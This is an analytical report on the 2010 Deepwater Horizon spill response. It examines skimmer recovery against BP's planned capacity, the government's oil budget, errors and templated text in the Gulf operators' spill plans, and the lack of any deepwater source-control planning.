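BP called in its two main contractors immediately after the explosion. By April 25 the slick measured 48 by 39 miles, and 17 vessels were on their way to skim it. Within a week of the sinking, the responders' assignment lists showed 26 vessels capable of working in deep water, seven tugs and three storage barges.

That slick was already very thin on average. At 62,000 barrels a day, the government's estimate of the initial flow rate, the well would have released about 186,000 barrels in three days. Spread evenly over an area of 48 by 39 miles, that oil would be 0.006 millimeters thick, and the example skimmer would encounter 2 barrels an hour. Real slicks are patchy, with thick streaks separated by sheen or open water, so recovery depended on finding the streaks.

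Skimming crews often failed to find the patches of oil. The US Coast Guard team reports that their vessels had no radar that could detect oil and no direct radio contact with spotter aircraft. Satellite images and thickness readings sometimes arrived after wind and currents had broken up the patch. The vessels often skimmed only sheen.

On one day soon after skimming began, 15 skimmers collected 20,237 barrels of oily mixture, or about 1,350 barrels each on average, although some of the vessels had a regulatory capacity of more than 10,000. If between a fifth and half of the mixture was oil, each skimmer recovered an average of 270 to 675 barrels of oil. The skimmer in the encounter-rate example recovers 420 barrels in 12 hours, which is within that range, but the regulatory formula would give 4,800 barrels for the same skimmer.

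Responders kept adding equipment, and by July as many as 76 skimmers were working offshore. Some came from Norway and, according to field reports, could work in rougher seas than the American ones and collected a much higher proportion of oil. In June, Coast Guard officers telephoned contractors around the country every day to ask for more skimmers. But the contractors had promised equipment to clients elsewhere, and the rules required them to keep some of it in place. The Coast Guard relaxed some of those requirements, but this did little to free up skimmers for use near the shore.

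The Coast Guard team found that the initial supply of boom and nearshore skimmers exceeded what the plans required. The surplus did not help much because the oil reaching the shallows was often tarry and full of debris. Many skimmers sat idle while workers did better with nets and absorbent material. The reviewers complained of a push to meet "unrealistic numeric goals" for equipment, with little regard for whether it suited the conditions. They also concluded that the flow far exceeded what BP's contractors could handle, even with all the national and international equipment that joined them.

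### Where the oil went

The government published an estimate of where the oil went in August 2010 and revised it in November after outside scientists reviewed the methods. The Federal Interagency Solutions Group's *Federal Interagency Group Issues Peer-Reviewed 'Oil Budget' Technical Documentation* (2010) gives both versions. The last column shows the November percentages multiplied by the government's total of 4.9 million barrels.

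| What happened to the oil | August estimate | November estimate | Approximate barrels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured at the well | 17% | 17% | 830,000 |
| Burned | 5% | 5% | 250,000 |
| Skimmed | 3% | 3% | 150,000 |
| Chemically dispersed | 8% | 16% | 780,000 |
| Naturally dispersed | 16% | 13% | 640,000 |
| Evaporated or dissolved | 25% | 23% | 1.1 million |
| Other, including slicks, tar balls and oil ashore | 26% | 23% | 1.1 million |

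Devices that captured oil at the wellhead, most of which BP had to build after the blowout, recovered more than five times as much oil as skimming. Burning also removed more than skimming, in about 400 fires. Crews gathered oil inside 500-foot lengths of fireproof boom and lit it. A single boom could hold 500 to 1,000 barrels, which often burned off within an hour. For most crudes, the oil must be at least 2 to 3 millimeters thick to burn, but burning does not require tanks or barges. Crews ran short of fireproof boom, and some imported replacements began to disintegrate after five minutes.

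The estimate for chemical dispersion is much less certain. The Federal Interagency Solutions Group put the true share between 10 and 29 percent. Most of the estimated 16 percent probably came from injecting dispersant directly into the leak, which nobody had tried before. The scientists expected each barrel of dispersant injected there to disperse 40 barrels of oil. Some of their experts thought the calculation greatly overestimated the effect, while others thought it underestimated it.

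The 3 percent figure for skimming is uncertain because nobody had measured how much oil was in the barges. The Federal Interagency Solutions Group assumed that 20 percent of the skimmed liquid was oil, with a range of 10 to 40 percent. It based this on earlier studies, in which about 33 percent of what skimmers collected in waves was oil or emulsion, and then allowed for the water in the emulsion. With that range, skimming would have recovered between 1.5 and 6 percent of the spill.

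The Coast Guard team assumed that half the skimmed liquid was oil, which would raise the share of the spill recovered to about 7.5 percent, though the team still reported 3 percent. If the spill was smaller, as the federal court found with its total of more than 3 million barrels, the government's figure of 150,000 skimmed barrels would be just under 5 percent. On any of these assumptions, skimming removed only a small part of the oil.

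The government estimates that skimmers recovered an average of about 1,800 barrels of oil a day from late April to mid-July 2010, or around 9,000 barrels a day of oil and water combined. BP had listed a recovery capacity of 491,721 barrels a day.

### How much each explanation accounts for

Comparing 1,800 barrels with 491,721 is not entirely fair, because skimmers could not collect oil that evaporated, dispersed or was piped up to a ship. The oil that was burned, skimmed or classed as "other" made up 31 percent of the total, or about 1.5 million barrels. Skimmers collected about a tenth of this oil, which averaged roughly 18,000 barrels a day. That fraction can be used to roughly test several explanations for the poor results.

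According to the November estimate, chemical dispersants made up to 780,000 barrels of oil unrecoverable by skimmers. If all of that oil had stayed on the surface and skimmers had recovered a tenth of it, their share of the spill would have risen from 3 percent to less than 5 percent. Heavy dispersant use therefore explains little of the shortfall.

Oil escaping nearly a mile down broke into droplets, some of which never surfaced, and the rest came up over a wide area. If the naturally dispersed oil had stayed on the surface and been recovered at the same rate, recovery would have risen by at most another 1.3 percentage points. The wide spread of the slick probably reduced recovery more, because it made the oil thinner, but that loss is hard to separate from the effect of ordinary spreading. BP knew that its regional plan covered deepwater wells, so the depth was not a surprise.

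Evaporation also removed far more oil than BP had planned for. The scientists estimated that 37 percent of the oil reaching the surface evaporated or dissolved on its first day, while BP had allowed only 5 percent over 12 hours for the exploratory well, where it expected heavier oil. This loss reduced both the amount skimmers could collect and the amount that needed collecting. Even if none of the oil that escaped capture at the well had evaporated or dispersed, skimmers recovering a tenth of it would have collected only about 8 percent of the spill.

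Many skimmers, and the boom that funneled oil to them, could not work in seas above 3 feet. Waves clearly prevented skimming on some days, although the Federal Interagency Solutions Group describes the seas as usually fairly calm. If waves had stopped the skimmers half the time, perfect weather would have doubled the share of the oil they collected, from 3 percent to 6 percent.

Weather is also a weak excuse, because the law required operators to plan for adverse weather and the 20 percent factor included sea state. In *A Review of Genwest's Final Report on Effective Daily Recovery Capacity (EDRC)* (2013), the National Research Council raised a more basic problem. If adverse weather means high seas, strong winds and poor visibility, skimming would be ineffective and perhaps unsafe. Discounting pump ratings cannot fix that, and the council suggested considering burning and dispersants alongside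 skimming.

Skimmers had to stay outside a safety zone that extended five miles from the well, because the site was crowded with vessels trying to stop the flow. The US Coast Guard team called this a significant cause of the poor results, since the oil had thinned by the time skimmers could reach it. The zone covered only about 80 square miles, roughly 4 percent of the slick's area on April 25, but it contained some of the thickest fresh oil.

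This reply could in principle explain more than the others. A skimmer that meets oil 1 millimeter thick instead of 0.1 collects ten times as much in an hour. But the reviewers did not estimate how much more the fleet would have recovered inside the zone, and only a limited number of vessels could have worked there safely among the rigs and fumes. Crowding at the wellhead is also predictable in a deepwater blowout, because ships must gather there to drill relief wells and work on the seabed. A realistic estimate of capacity would have assumed that skimmers had to work some distance away.

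The formula can be defended as a planning standard that was never meant to be a forecast. Regulators needed a simple number that they could calculate for every skimmer without guessing the weather or the thickness of a future slick, and the standard did make companies hire large fleets. Much of the gap between capacity on paper and actual recovery arose because the formula relied on pump ratings, which don't measure how much oil a skimmer recovers at sea.

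But the rule required operators to use the calculated rate to decide whether they had "sufficient recovery capacity" for their worst case. BP's rate of 491,721 barrels a day easily met this test. The Coast Guard team concluded that the formula had proved a highly inaccurate and unreliable measure of how skimmers might perform. It was also a poor way to compare fleets, because a company could double its credited capacity by buying bigger pumps without sweeping any more water.

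## What the plans of BP and other Gulf operators said

BP's skimming and dispersant figures are in Appendix H, which takes up 45 of the 582 pages in its regional plan. The other pages cover whom to call, who takes charge, how to estimate the size of a slick, what to protect and which forms to fill in. Some of the mistakes in those pages became notorious within weeks of the explosion. Four other large oil companies had plans much like BP's.

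### The parts of BP's plan

BP's plan has 22 sections and 12 appendices. BP describes Section 1, the 116-page Quick Guide, as concise. The next sections cover the response team, its command post and the agencies it has to notify. Later sections cover assessing a spill, identifying wildlife and places at risk, protecting the shore, moving equipment, removing oil, disposing of waste and treating oiled animals. The last few deal with dispersants, burning and record-keeping. The appendices include contracts, training records and advice on talking to the press.

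Much of this is reference material. The plan's table of contents and page numbers give a rough count:

| Part of the plan | Lists, forms and inventories | Approximate pages |
|---|---|---|
| Quick Guide | Contacts, facilities, equipment, forms, blank pages for notes | 70 |
| Sections 7 to 9 | BP staff, government agencies, outside experts | 40 |
| Appendix A | Platforms and pipelines | 13 |
| Appendix F | Suppliers, hospitals, hotels, news media | 24 |
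| Appendix G | Report forms | 14 |
| Appendix L | Incident command forms | 45 |

In *Did Anyone Actually Read BP’s Oil Spill Response Plan?*, a press release from the advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, the marine conservationist Rick Steiner said that the plan consisted largely of lists, phone numbers and blank forms. These fill a little over 200 pages, or about 35 percent of the plan, so "largely" is fair only if one also counts material such as training records, job checklists and the safety data sheets for dispersants.

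Lists can be useful in a spill plan, since someone dealing with a spill at night needs phone numbers more than prose. But some of the length of BP's plan is repetition. The spill report form appears in the Quick Guide, Section 7 and Appendix G, and nearly identical instructions for measuring a slick appear in Sections 1 and 10.

Appendix E of BP's plan, "Response Equipment", is a single page that names BP's two main contractors and gives a web address for each one's equipment list. In all three worst-case scenarios, BP promises to call on "the resources identified in the attached Appendix E", but the page lists no skimmers or vessels. The plan partly makes up for this elsewhere, with four pages in the Quick Guide on the contractors' locations and equipment, and equipment tables in Appendix H.

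### Errors in the lists

The Response Group, the Houston firm that prepared the plan, stated in its revision log for June 2009 that it had updated "all internal and external contact information". Yet Appendix F still named Dr. Peter Lutz of the University of Miami among its national specialists in wildlife and marine life. Lutz, a sea turtle expert, had moved to another Florida university almost 20 years earlier and died in 2005, according to an Associated Press analysis that The Christian Science Monitor carried in June 2010.

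The reporters also found wrong names and numbers for several marine scientists at Texas A&M University, and out-of-service phone numbers for the marine mammal stranding networks in Louisiana and Florida. Some of the mistakes were apparent from the text alone. One Texas A&M scientist is "Dr. Wursid" in Section 9 and "Dr. Bernard Wursig" in Appendix F, with a different number in each place. Two diving companies in Appendix F have the same phone and fax numbers.

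The web address for the Marine Spill Response Corporation, one of the two main contractors, was also wrong. The Christian Science Monitor reported that it led to a defunct Japanese-language page, while PEER said it led to a Japanese home shopping site.

BP's plan lists 25 numbered posts on the company's own response team, but 17 of them have "TBD" (to be determined) in place of a name. These include the safety officer, the liaison officer, the information officer and the head of the wildlife branch. BP did name people to command the response, run its operations and planning, and work on stopping the flow.

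The best-known error is in Section 11, which covers identifying what a spill might harm. A table headed "Sensitive Biological & Human-Use Resources" includes walruses, sea otters, sea lions and seals, none of which live in the Gulf. BP introduced the table as a general list of the resources most sensitive to oil, drawn from past spills, though press accounts usually described it as a list of local species. Its general purpose makes the inclusion of these animals a little more understandable, but it also makes the table less useful. Beside each animal is a generic note, such as "haul outs" or "population concentration areas", that doesn't identify any place in the Gulf.

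The National Commission traced the passage to NOAA websites in its final report. Someone had copied five pages of the section, half its length, apparently without checking what applied to the Gulf. PEER guessed that BP had taken the passage from its plans for the Arctic, which is unlikely because the same table includes manatees, coral reefs and alligators. The section also ranks shorelines by sensitivity, starting with exposed rocky cliffs and platforms that waves have cut into bedrock, both rare in Louisiana.

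A responder would have had to look outside BP's plan to find out what was at risk in a particular place. In the exploratory-well scenario, BP identifies Plaquemines Parish, at the mouth of the Mississippi, as the place oil was most likely to reach, and refers the reader to Section 11 for sources on the parish's resources. Section 11 lists state atlases, federal maps and the government's area plans. Section 9 has phone numbers for the wildlife refuges.

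Appendix I, for oceanographic and meteorological information, contains only a note that it does not apply to a regional plan. PEER criticized the lack of such data, and the Associated Press reporters noticed that BP never mentions the Loop Current, which can carry water from the Gulf around Florida and into the Atlantic. BP did arrange for The Response Group to forecast the movement of an actual slick from conditions at the time. A live forecast is better than averages for tracking a slick, but planners who never considered the Loop Current would have little reason to think about Florida.

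Some criticism from that summer was unfair. PEER objected to an instruction in the media appendix not to promise, in press statements, to restore "property, ecology, or anything else" to normal. BP's lawyers were probably thinking of liability, but a company shouldn't promise to restore a marsh if it doesn't know whether it can. The same appendix tells staff to give the estimated size of the spill and the area it covers.

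### One shoreline response for three spills

BP's three worst cases were a pipeline leak of 28,033 barrels, a spill of 177,400 barrels from the Thunder Horse platform, and a well flowing at 250,000 barrels a day. BP changed the skimming, storage and evaporation figures between scenarios but used the same passage in all three to describe what would happen if the oil moved toward land.

BP's passage on shoreline protection runs to about 170 words. It says the effect on the shore "would depend upon existing environmental conditions". The response "may include" boom along beaches, and protective or absorbent boom along vegetated shores. The Response Group would forecast the oil's path. Responders would consult the area plan, The Response Group and the unified command about what to protect first, and supervisors could adjust the equipment to suit the site.

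Some repetition across BP's three discharge scenarios is reasonable, because crews would boom a given marsh in much the same way whether the oil came from a pipeline or a well. But the amount of boom and the number of crews needed depend on how much oil is coming, how long it keeps coming and how many miles of coast it threatens. The largest discharge is almost nine times the smallest, even if the well flows for only one day. BP gives no length of boom, number of workers or order of priority for any of the three.

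BP left those details to the area plan. The Coast Guard's preparedness review found that the area plans for coasts with offshore drilling did not consider worst-case blowouts, so neither BP's plan nor the government's included an estimate of what it would take to protect the coast from a blowout like Macondo.

Boom soon ran short. Local officials all along the coast complained about the supply, according to The Christian Science Monitor, and Alabama's governor said the Coast Guard had left the state exposed by moving boom to Louisiana. BP had written in its plan that boom does not work well in seas above three or four feet. Neither of its plans discussed how states would share a limited supply.

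### The 21 percent chance

For each scenario, BP listed the chance that oil would touch particular counties and Louisiana parishes. The figures came from the MMS's Oil Spill Risk Analysis Model, which simulates how spills drift, using historical winds and currents. For simulated spills that start in one area of the Gulf, the model calculates the percentage that touch each stretch of coast within 3, 10 and 30 days.

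These are some of the results for Living Color, the planned well behind the 250,000-barrel figure:

| County or parish | Within 3 days | Within 10 days | Within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaquemines, Louisiana | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| St. Bernard, Louisiana | – | 1% | 3% |
| Terrebonne, Louisiana | – | 1% | 2% |
| Lafourche, Louisiana | – | 1% | 2% |
| Mobile, Alabama | – | – | 1% |
| Escambia, Florida | – | – | 1% |

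The 21 percent is the chance of oil reaching one Louisiana parish, though The Christian Science Monitor describes it as the chance of oil reaching the Louisiana coast. The 30-day figures for all the counties and parishes on BP's list add up to 39 percent. Some simulated spills may have reached more than one of them, so the chance of oil reaching at least one was between 21 and 39 percent.

A sheen of oil reached the Mississippi delta nine days after the explosion. The model's 14 percent chance of landfall within 10 days is a fairer comparison than the 21 percent chance within a month, which the reporters used. A 14 percent chance is about one in seven, so the early landfall does not prove the model wrong.

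The percentages are hard to apply to a blowout because they describe what happens to a single batch of oil that starts drifting at one time. A blowout releases new oil every day into changing winds and currents. Even if the first week's oil drifts out to sea, the tenth week's may not.

A simplified calculation gives a sense of the difference. Suppose that a well releases one batch of oil a week, that each batch has a 21 percent chance of reaching Plaquemines Parish within 30 days of its release, and that the batches drift independently. The chance that a given batch misses is 0.79, so the chance that at least one of *n* batches reaches the parish is:

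*chance of contact = 1 − 0.79ⁿ*

| Weeks of flow | Chance for Plaquemines Parish (21% per batch) | Chance for a county at 1% per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 1% |
| 4 | 61% | 4% |
| 12 | 94% | 11% |

Macondo flowed for a little over 12 weeks. Winds and currents persist, so one week's drift resembles the next, but conditions in the Gulf do change over three months. Contact was therefore much more likely than BP's table suggested. If conditions had never changed, every batch of oil would have gone the same way and the chance of contact would have stayed at 21 percent.

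The percentages also don't depend on the amount of oil. The model counts a contact whether a few barrels arrive or a hundred thousand, so a minor leak and a blowout from the same starting point would have the same percentage. A planner who read 21 percent as the risk to the coast would have underestimated both how likely oil was to arrive and how much would arrive.

BP was even more optimistic in its exploration plan for Macondo. It expected "no significant adverse impacts" on the coast because the well was 48 miles offshore and because of "the response capabilities that would be implemented". The second reason depended on skimming capacity, which turned out to be far lower than BP's figures.

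### Four other companies and one contractor

Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil and Shell also drilled in the deep Gulf and had regional plans. Congressional investigators compared these four plans with BP's in 2010 and found that The Response Group had worked on all five. The National Commission later reported that the four were nearly identical to BP's, with equally impressive and unrealistic claims about capacity.

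The cover of Shell's *Oil Spill Response Plan* (2010) has a graphics credit with The Response Group's web address and the phone number BP gives for that firm. The two companies' opening guides share a good deal of wording. Both companies describe their guide as a concise set of "easy-to-follow instructions" and define sheen, dark oil and black oil in nearly the same sentences. Both also advise, in slightly different words, rounding off the estimated volume of a spill so that nobody mistakes it for a precise figure.

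Both guides also have the same table for estimating a slick's thickness from its color. For the darkest category, BP gives 1,332 gallons per square mile and Shell gives 0.00043 gallons per square yard, which works out to the same amount. BP credits the table to NOAA, and Shell credits it to a Coast Guard field guide from 2000.

The guides differ in other ways:

| | BP | Shell |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the opening guide | 116 pages | 28 pages |
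| Safety and liaison officers | "TBD" | Two named people for each post |
| Head of operations | BP employees | A contractor's employee, with a Shell employee as one of two alternates |
| Technical specialists | The Response Group | A named Shell employee |

Shell also lists a spill hotline and a command center with a satellite phone, and tells staff to contact someone more senior if they can't reach their supervisor. Its guide is oddly suited to small spills. The incident form has boxes for spills of less than one barrel, more than one barrel and more than five. It also has a place for the person reporting the spill to grade the damage to Shell's reputation.

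Shell had evidently put some work of its own into the document. It used the same contractor as BP and still filled in its roster, so BP was responsible for the vacancies in its own roster.

### The hearing of June 15, 2010

Executives of the five companies testified before a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee while the well was still flowing. They were Rex Tillerson of ExxonMobil, John Watson of Chevron, James Mulva of ConocoPhillips, Marvin Odum of Shell and Lamar McKay of BP America.

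Edward Markey, the subcommittee's chairman, told them that their five plans were 90 percent identical in content. Three of the other companies' plans also mentioned walruses, and two of those three also listed Lutz. Markey's percentage more plausibly describes the plans' topics, claims and equipment. It cannot be a measure of matching words, at least in the opening guides of BP and Shell, where whole pages differ.

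Henry Waxman, the chairman of the full committee, compared the worst-case spills that the companies said they could handle. BP's figure was 250,000 barrels a day, Chevron's and Shell's were each more than 200,000, and ExxonMobil's was more than 150,000. All were well above the flow from Macondo, and Waxman dismissed the plans as paper exercises. He also pointed out that ExxonMobil's plan had 40 pages on dealing with the media and nine on removing oil. BP's media appendix has seven pages.

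Tillerson admitted that the walruses were an embarrassment. He said Lutz's work remained important after the scientist's death, but the plan listed Lutz as someone to telephone.

The executives of the other companies mostly argued that they would not have drilled the well as BP had. That argument was about preventing a blowout and left open whether they could have cleaned up after one. Tillerson said that the industry was not well equipped to deal with a spill of this kind and that there would be damage, which was why companies put their effort into prevention.

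The regulations offer one way to reconcile that admission with the figures Waxman had just read out, which otherwise seem to contradict it. BP had certified in its exploration plan that it could respond to a worst-case discharge "to the maximum extent practicable", and the rules defined that phrase by the limits of available technology. A company could therefore sign the statement truthfully while expecting to recover very little oil, though few people outside the industry would have understood it that way.

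BP was less forthcoming than Tillerson when the Associated Press sent it a long list of questions about its plans. BP spokesman Daren Beaudo said that many elements of the response had worked well, that the company was greatly disappointed by the oil on the shore, and that investigators would review the planning. The Interior Department also deferred to the investigations.

### Which errors mattered

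If The Response Group had deleted the walruses, replaced Lutz with a living expert and corrected the web address, the response would have gone almost exactly as it did. The mention of walruses would not have misdirected any crews. Appendix F lists other wildlife specialists under the same heading as Lutz, including two bird rescue organizations. BP had phone numbers for its main contractors and called them in immediately after the explosion, so the dead link did not hinder it.

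These mistakes are mainly evidence of how carefully people had read the plan. Molly Lutcavage, a marine scientist who had worked with Lutz for years, told the reporters she was shocked by how little attention a real contingency plan had received. Lutz's entry was still there after an update of "all" contacts, which strongly suggests that nobody had tried the number. The same entry appeared in two other companies' plans, which strengthens the evidence because their staff could also have noticed the mistake.

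Carelessness about wildlife contacts does not prove carelessness about flow rates. The Response Group updated the contact lists, but BP calculated the 250,000-barrel figure itself. BP's staff may have taken care over that figure and skipped the rest of the plan, as often happens with long documents.

Other faults could have done real damage:

- **The color table.** The Associated Press reported that an internationally accepted method would give volumes 100 times higher. The slick of April 25 covered about 1,872 square miles. Even if all of it had been in the darkest category, BP's table would have put it at about 59,000 barrels. The well had probably released around 186,000 by then, and evaporation is unlikely to account for the whole difference. The table was not to blame for the low official estimate, which came from video. But anyone who used it to check that estimate could have come away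 falsely reassured.
- **The empty roster.** A response that grew to 47,000 people did not depend on 25 posts, and BP could bring in contractors to fill them. The gaps would have mattered most in the first day or two, when a safety officer and someone to deal with local officials are hardest to improvise.
- **The shoreline passage.** This was probably the most harmful of the three. Without an estimate of the boom and crews that a long blowout would require, BP had no way to discover beforehand that it would run short.

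The plans only partly covered the treatment of oiled wildlife. BP's had a section on it that included space requirements for a rehabilitation center. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the plans didn't explain in detail how to clean birds, and in early May at least 80 Louisiana prisoners learned how from a presentation and a video. PEER said BP's plan had no measures to keep disease from spreading among captured animals, a serious risk after the Exxon Valdez spill.

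BP also left out any method for stopping a deepwater blowout, which mattered more than everything else in the plan.

### Shared templates and shared equipment

Some of the similarity between the five plans was harmless. The companies followed the same regulations and drilled in the same waters off the same coast. BP kept a heading for Appendix I only to note that the appendix did not apply, which suggests that BP was working from a standard outline. A common layout also helps Coast Guard officers and contractors who know one company's plan find things quickly in another's.

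The companies shared people too. Shell's head of operations for a spill worked for O'Brien's, a response consultancy in Louisiana that BP also had under contract. Companies that rely on the same firms to do the work have little reason to invent their own procedures.

A mistake in a shared template reaches every company that uses it. Five independent plans might have disagreed about the thickness of dark oil or the boom needed for a month-long blowout, which would have given someone a reason to investigate. Agreement among plans from one contractor is very little evidence that they are correct. The Response Group's role in BP's plan was unusually broad. It wrote the document, supplied the shoreline guides, filled the post of technical specialist and, in a spill, would forecast the slick's drift.

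The companies also relied on some of the same equipment. Shell's notification chart lists the Marine Spill Response Corporation, one of BP's two main suppliers of skimmers, as the first outside contractor to call. Markey's committee found the same response equipment in all five plans.

This is double counting only if one expects several spills at once. A town's households can all rely on one fire station because their houses rarely burn on the same night. Similarly, each operator had to show only that it could respond to its own worst-case spill. Adding the five companies' capacities together would be a mistake, but none of them had to do that.

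On paper, the shared fleet could have handled two worst-case spills at once. BP listed a recovery rate of 491,721 barrels a day, which was more than its own worst case and the 200,000 barrels a day Waxman gave for Shell's combined. That margin existed only because the recovery rate was based on pump ratings.

Even in a single spill, BP could not count on getting all the equipment it had listed, because the contractors had to hold some back for their other clients.

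## Why the plans had no way to stop a deepwater blowout

BP planned mainly for oil that had already reached the water. Skimmers, boom and dispersant can limit the damage for a while, but the oil keeps flowing until someone closes the well. Stopping or capturing the flow at the well is called source control, and in April 2010 the only tested method in deep water was a relief well.

### What BP wrote about source control

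Section 6 of BP's regional plan has one page headed "Source Control", which lists three steps. First, safety systems sound an alarm and automatically shut down part or all of the platform. If they fail, an operator closes valves by hand, as long as this doesn't expose anyone to the leak. If that fails too, BP would activate the spill plan and "assemble a team of technical experts to respond to the situation".

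The team would consist of people who knew the facility, such as foremen, production superintendents and drilling engineers. The page describes no methods for stopping a leak and does not mention blowout preventers, relief wells or caps. The three steps suit a leaking pipe or tank on a platform, where closing a valve normally ends the leak. BP did list 12 people under source control.

BP had a skimming and dispersant scenario for a deepwater blowout, but it did not explain how it would stop the flow. PEER's complaint that BP's plan contained nothing on how to cope with such a blowout is therefore fair only if it refers to stopping the flow.

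The "Deepwater Well Control" section of BP's exploration plan for Macondo is one sentence, which states that BP can afford to drill a relief well and conduct other emergency operations. Under the next heading, "Blowout Scenario", BP wrote that the MMS did not require one for this project.

### The missing blowout scenario

A blowout scenario was the part of an exploration plan in which an operator had to estimate a blowout's daily flow, the total spill and the longest time the well might flow. The operator also had to describe how it would stop the blowout, how long a relief well would take, and whether the flow might stop by itself.

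The Associated Press' *Rule change helped BP on Gulf project* reported that under an April 2008 MMS notice, Gulf operators needed a scenario only if their project met one of five conditions. *Supplemental Information Regarding Federal Regulation of Deepwater Drilling* (2010), a memo by the majority staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, traces the exemption to 2003, when there were four conditions.

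One condition was a plan to install a "surface facility" in water more than 1,312 feet deep. Macondo lay under almost 5,000 feet, but BP and an MMS official told the reporters that the term meant a production platform, not a drilling rig. However, the MMS's rules on spill response plans treated a floating rig as a facility while it was drilling.

The exemption made little sense for exploratory wells, because operators know least about those reservoirs. An anonymous MMS official said that parts of the requirement were impractical for some deepwater projects. BP supplied a flow estimate for Macondo anyway, so the estimate was evidently not the problem there.

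To write a scenario, BP would have had to multiply the flow of 162,000 barrels a day by the number of days it would last. BP expected each Macondo well to take 100 days to drill, and Doug Suttles, its chief operating officer for exploration and production, later estimated about the same for a relief well. At that rate, 100 days of flow comes to 16.2 million barrels, more than three times the government's estimate for the actual spill. The real total would be lower because the flow declines as a reservoir empties, but it would still have been hard to reconcile with BP's assurances about the coast.

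BP's regional plan left the method of stopping a leak to a team that the company would assemble afterwards. BP spokesman William Salvin argued that the plan was detailed enough to deal with a blowout, but Associated Press reporters found that it did not address all the requirements for a scenario.

### A 4,600-barrel spill and a 250,000-barrel day

The MMS's environmental reviews also treated a long blowout as negligible. Federal agencies have to study the environmental effects of major decisions, and the MMS did this in stages. The House committee's staff described four steps that led to Macondo:

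- **April 2007:** The MMS published an impact statement covering 11 lease sales in the Gulf. It described blowouts as "rare events and of short duration" and expected a subsurface blowout to have a negligible effect on fish.
- **October 2007:** A shorter assessment of Lease Sale 206 found no new significant impacts, so the MMS did not prepare another full statement.
- **March 2008:** The MMS held the sale, and BP bid $34 million for the Macondo block.
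- **April 2009:** The MMS approved BP's exploration plan under a "categorical exclusion", which spared the project a detailed review of its own.

In the 2007 statement, the MMS considered spills of more than 1,000 barrels "large" and gave 4,600 barrels as the most likely size of such a spill. It expected six of the lease sales, including Lease Sale 206, to result in no more than 26,500 barrels spilled offshore over 40 years. At BP's worst-case rate, the Macondo well would release 4,600 barrels in 41 minutes and 26,500 in about four hours.

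BP was similarly reassuring in its exploration plan, where it repeatedly called an accidental spill "unlikely", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Document*, an Associated Press story from April 30, 2010. BP also expected a spill to affect water quality only temporarily. Yet in the same filing, it compared Macondo's worst case of 162,000 barrels a day with the 300,000 in the regional plan then in force. The June 2009 revision lowered the regional figure to 250,000.

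BP described a blowout of 250,000 barrels or more a day in one document and predicted no significant harm to the coast in another. The MMS received both. In its letter approving the exploration plan, the agency advised BP to be careful while drilling because of signs of shallow gas and possible water flow, but did not mention a blowout from the reservoir.

These statements do not strictly contradict each other, because the most likely size of a large spill differs from the worst case, and a company can think a blowout unlikely while still estimating how bad it would be. But the most likely size is a poor guide to how much harm a drilling program could do. Macondo released about a thousand times 4,600 barrels. If just one large spill in a thousand were that big, it would release about as much oil as the other 999 combined.

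### What the industry and the MMS already knew

The industry's record seemed to support the MMS's optimism. In 2001, a White House energy task force under Vice President Dick Cheney called the environmental record of offshore drilling "impressive." MMS engineers later counted 39 blowouts in US federal waters from 1992 to 2006, none of which caused a major oil spill. That was one blowout for every 387 wells, compared with one for every 246 over the previous two decades.

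But much of that experience came from shallow water. The number of producing wells in more than 1,000 feet of water rose from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009.

If they lost control of a well, operators relied on the blowout preventer's blind shear ram to cut the pipe and seal it. The Deepwater Horizon had only one. The House committee's staff listed several warnings that the MMS received about such equipment:

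| Date | Report | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2001 | SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute | Every preventer on a deepwater well should have two blind shear rams |
| December 2002 | West Engineering Services | A "grim picture" of the chance that shear rams would work in an emergency |
| March 2003 | West Engineering Services | Underwater robots should be able to supply enough pressure to cut the pipe, with a safety margin |
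| September 2004 | West Engineering Services | On some rigs, nobody had considered critical issues that determine whether the rams would cut the pipe |

The MMS revised its drilling rules in 2003 but did not require a second ram. It told operators to show in their permit applications that the ram they had could cut the pipe. Frank Patton, the MMS engineer in charge of drilling permits for the New Orleans district, testified in 2010 that nobody had ever told him to look for this information.

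The Gulf of Mexico had also had a long blowout before. In June 1979, the Mexican state oil company Pemex lost control of Ixtoc 1, an exploratory well in about 160 feet of water in the southern Gulf. The blowout preventer failed to seal the well. Pemex pumped in mud, dropped steel and lead balls into the well, and placed a steel cone over the leak to collect oil. The well flowed for more than nine months and released roughly 3 million barrels before relief wells allowed crews to seal it. In 2010, BP tried versions of all these methods in water thirty times as deep.

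Ixtoc was three decades old by then, but the Montara well, off northwestern Australia, had blown out as recently as August 2009. It flowed for more than ten weeks, until a relief well reached it on the fifth attempt. Both blowouts lasted far longer than the 30 days that US rules required operators to prepare for.

The MMS had studied deepwater spills too. In a January 2000 notice, it told operators that existing models could not adequately predict how oil from a deepwater spill would move, and said it would require a better one. That June, the MMS and a group of oil companies released oil, diesel and natural gas at a depth of 844 meters off Norway, in an experiment called Deep Spill. Oil began to reach the surface after about an hour, while the gas dissolved on the way up. But the MMS never required a better model. Its 2004 drift statistics still covered only spills that start at the surface,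 and in 2006 it told operators to keep using them.

The Deep Spill experiment studied where spilled oil goes and did not test ways to stop or collect it. In the rising plume, the researchers saw no hydrates, which are ice-like solids that gas and water can form in cold water under high pressure. This was weak evidence that a dome placed over a leak would stay free of hydrates, because a dome traps gas and water together.

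### Closing the blowout preventer

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Stopping the Spill*, another draft working paper by the commission's staff, describes what BP tried after the explosion. BP ran several efforts at once and had almost unlimited money to spend on them. These were the main ones:

| Method | Dates in 2010 | Result |
|---|---|---|
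| Closing the preventer with robots | April 21 to May 5 | Failed |
| Containment dome | May 6 to 7 | Clogged before it was in place |
| Riser insertion tube | May 16 to 25 | Collected about 22,000 barrels |
| Top kill and junk shot | May 26 to 28 | Failed |
| Top hat and other collection systems | June 3 to mid-July | Captured part of the flow |
| Capping stack | July 10 to 15 | Stopped the flow |
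| Static kill | August 3 to 5 | Filled the well with mud and cement |
| Relief well | May 2 to September 19 | Sealed the well near the bottom |

Closing the preventer was the fastest option. Remotely operated vehicles, which are underwater robots that pilots on ships control by cable, can plug into a panel on the preventer and pump in fluid to move its rams. They can also trigger its emergency systems, one of which should close the ram when the preventer loses contact with the rig, and another when the rig drifts away.

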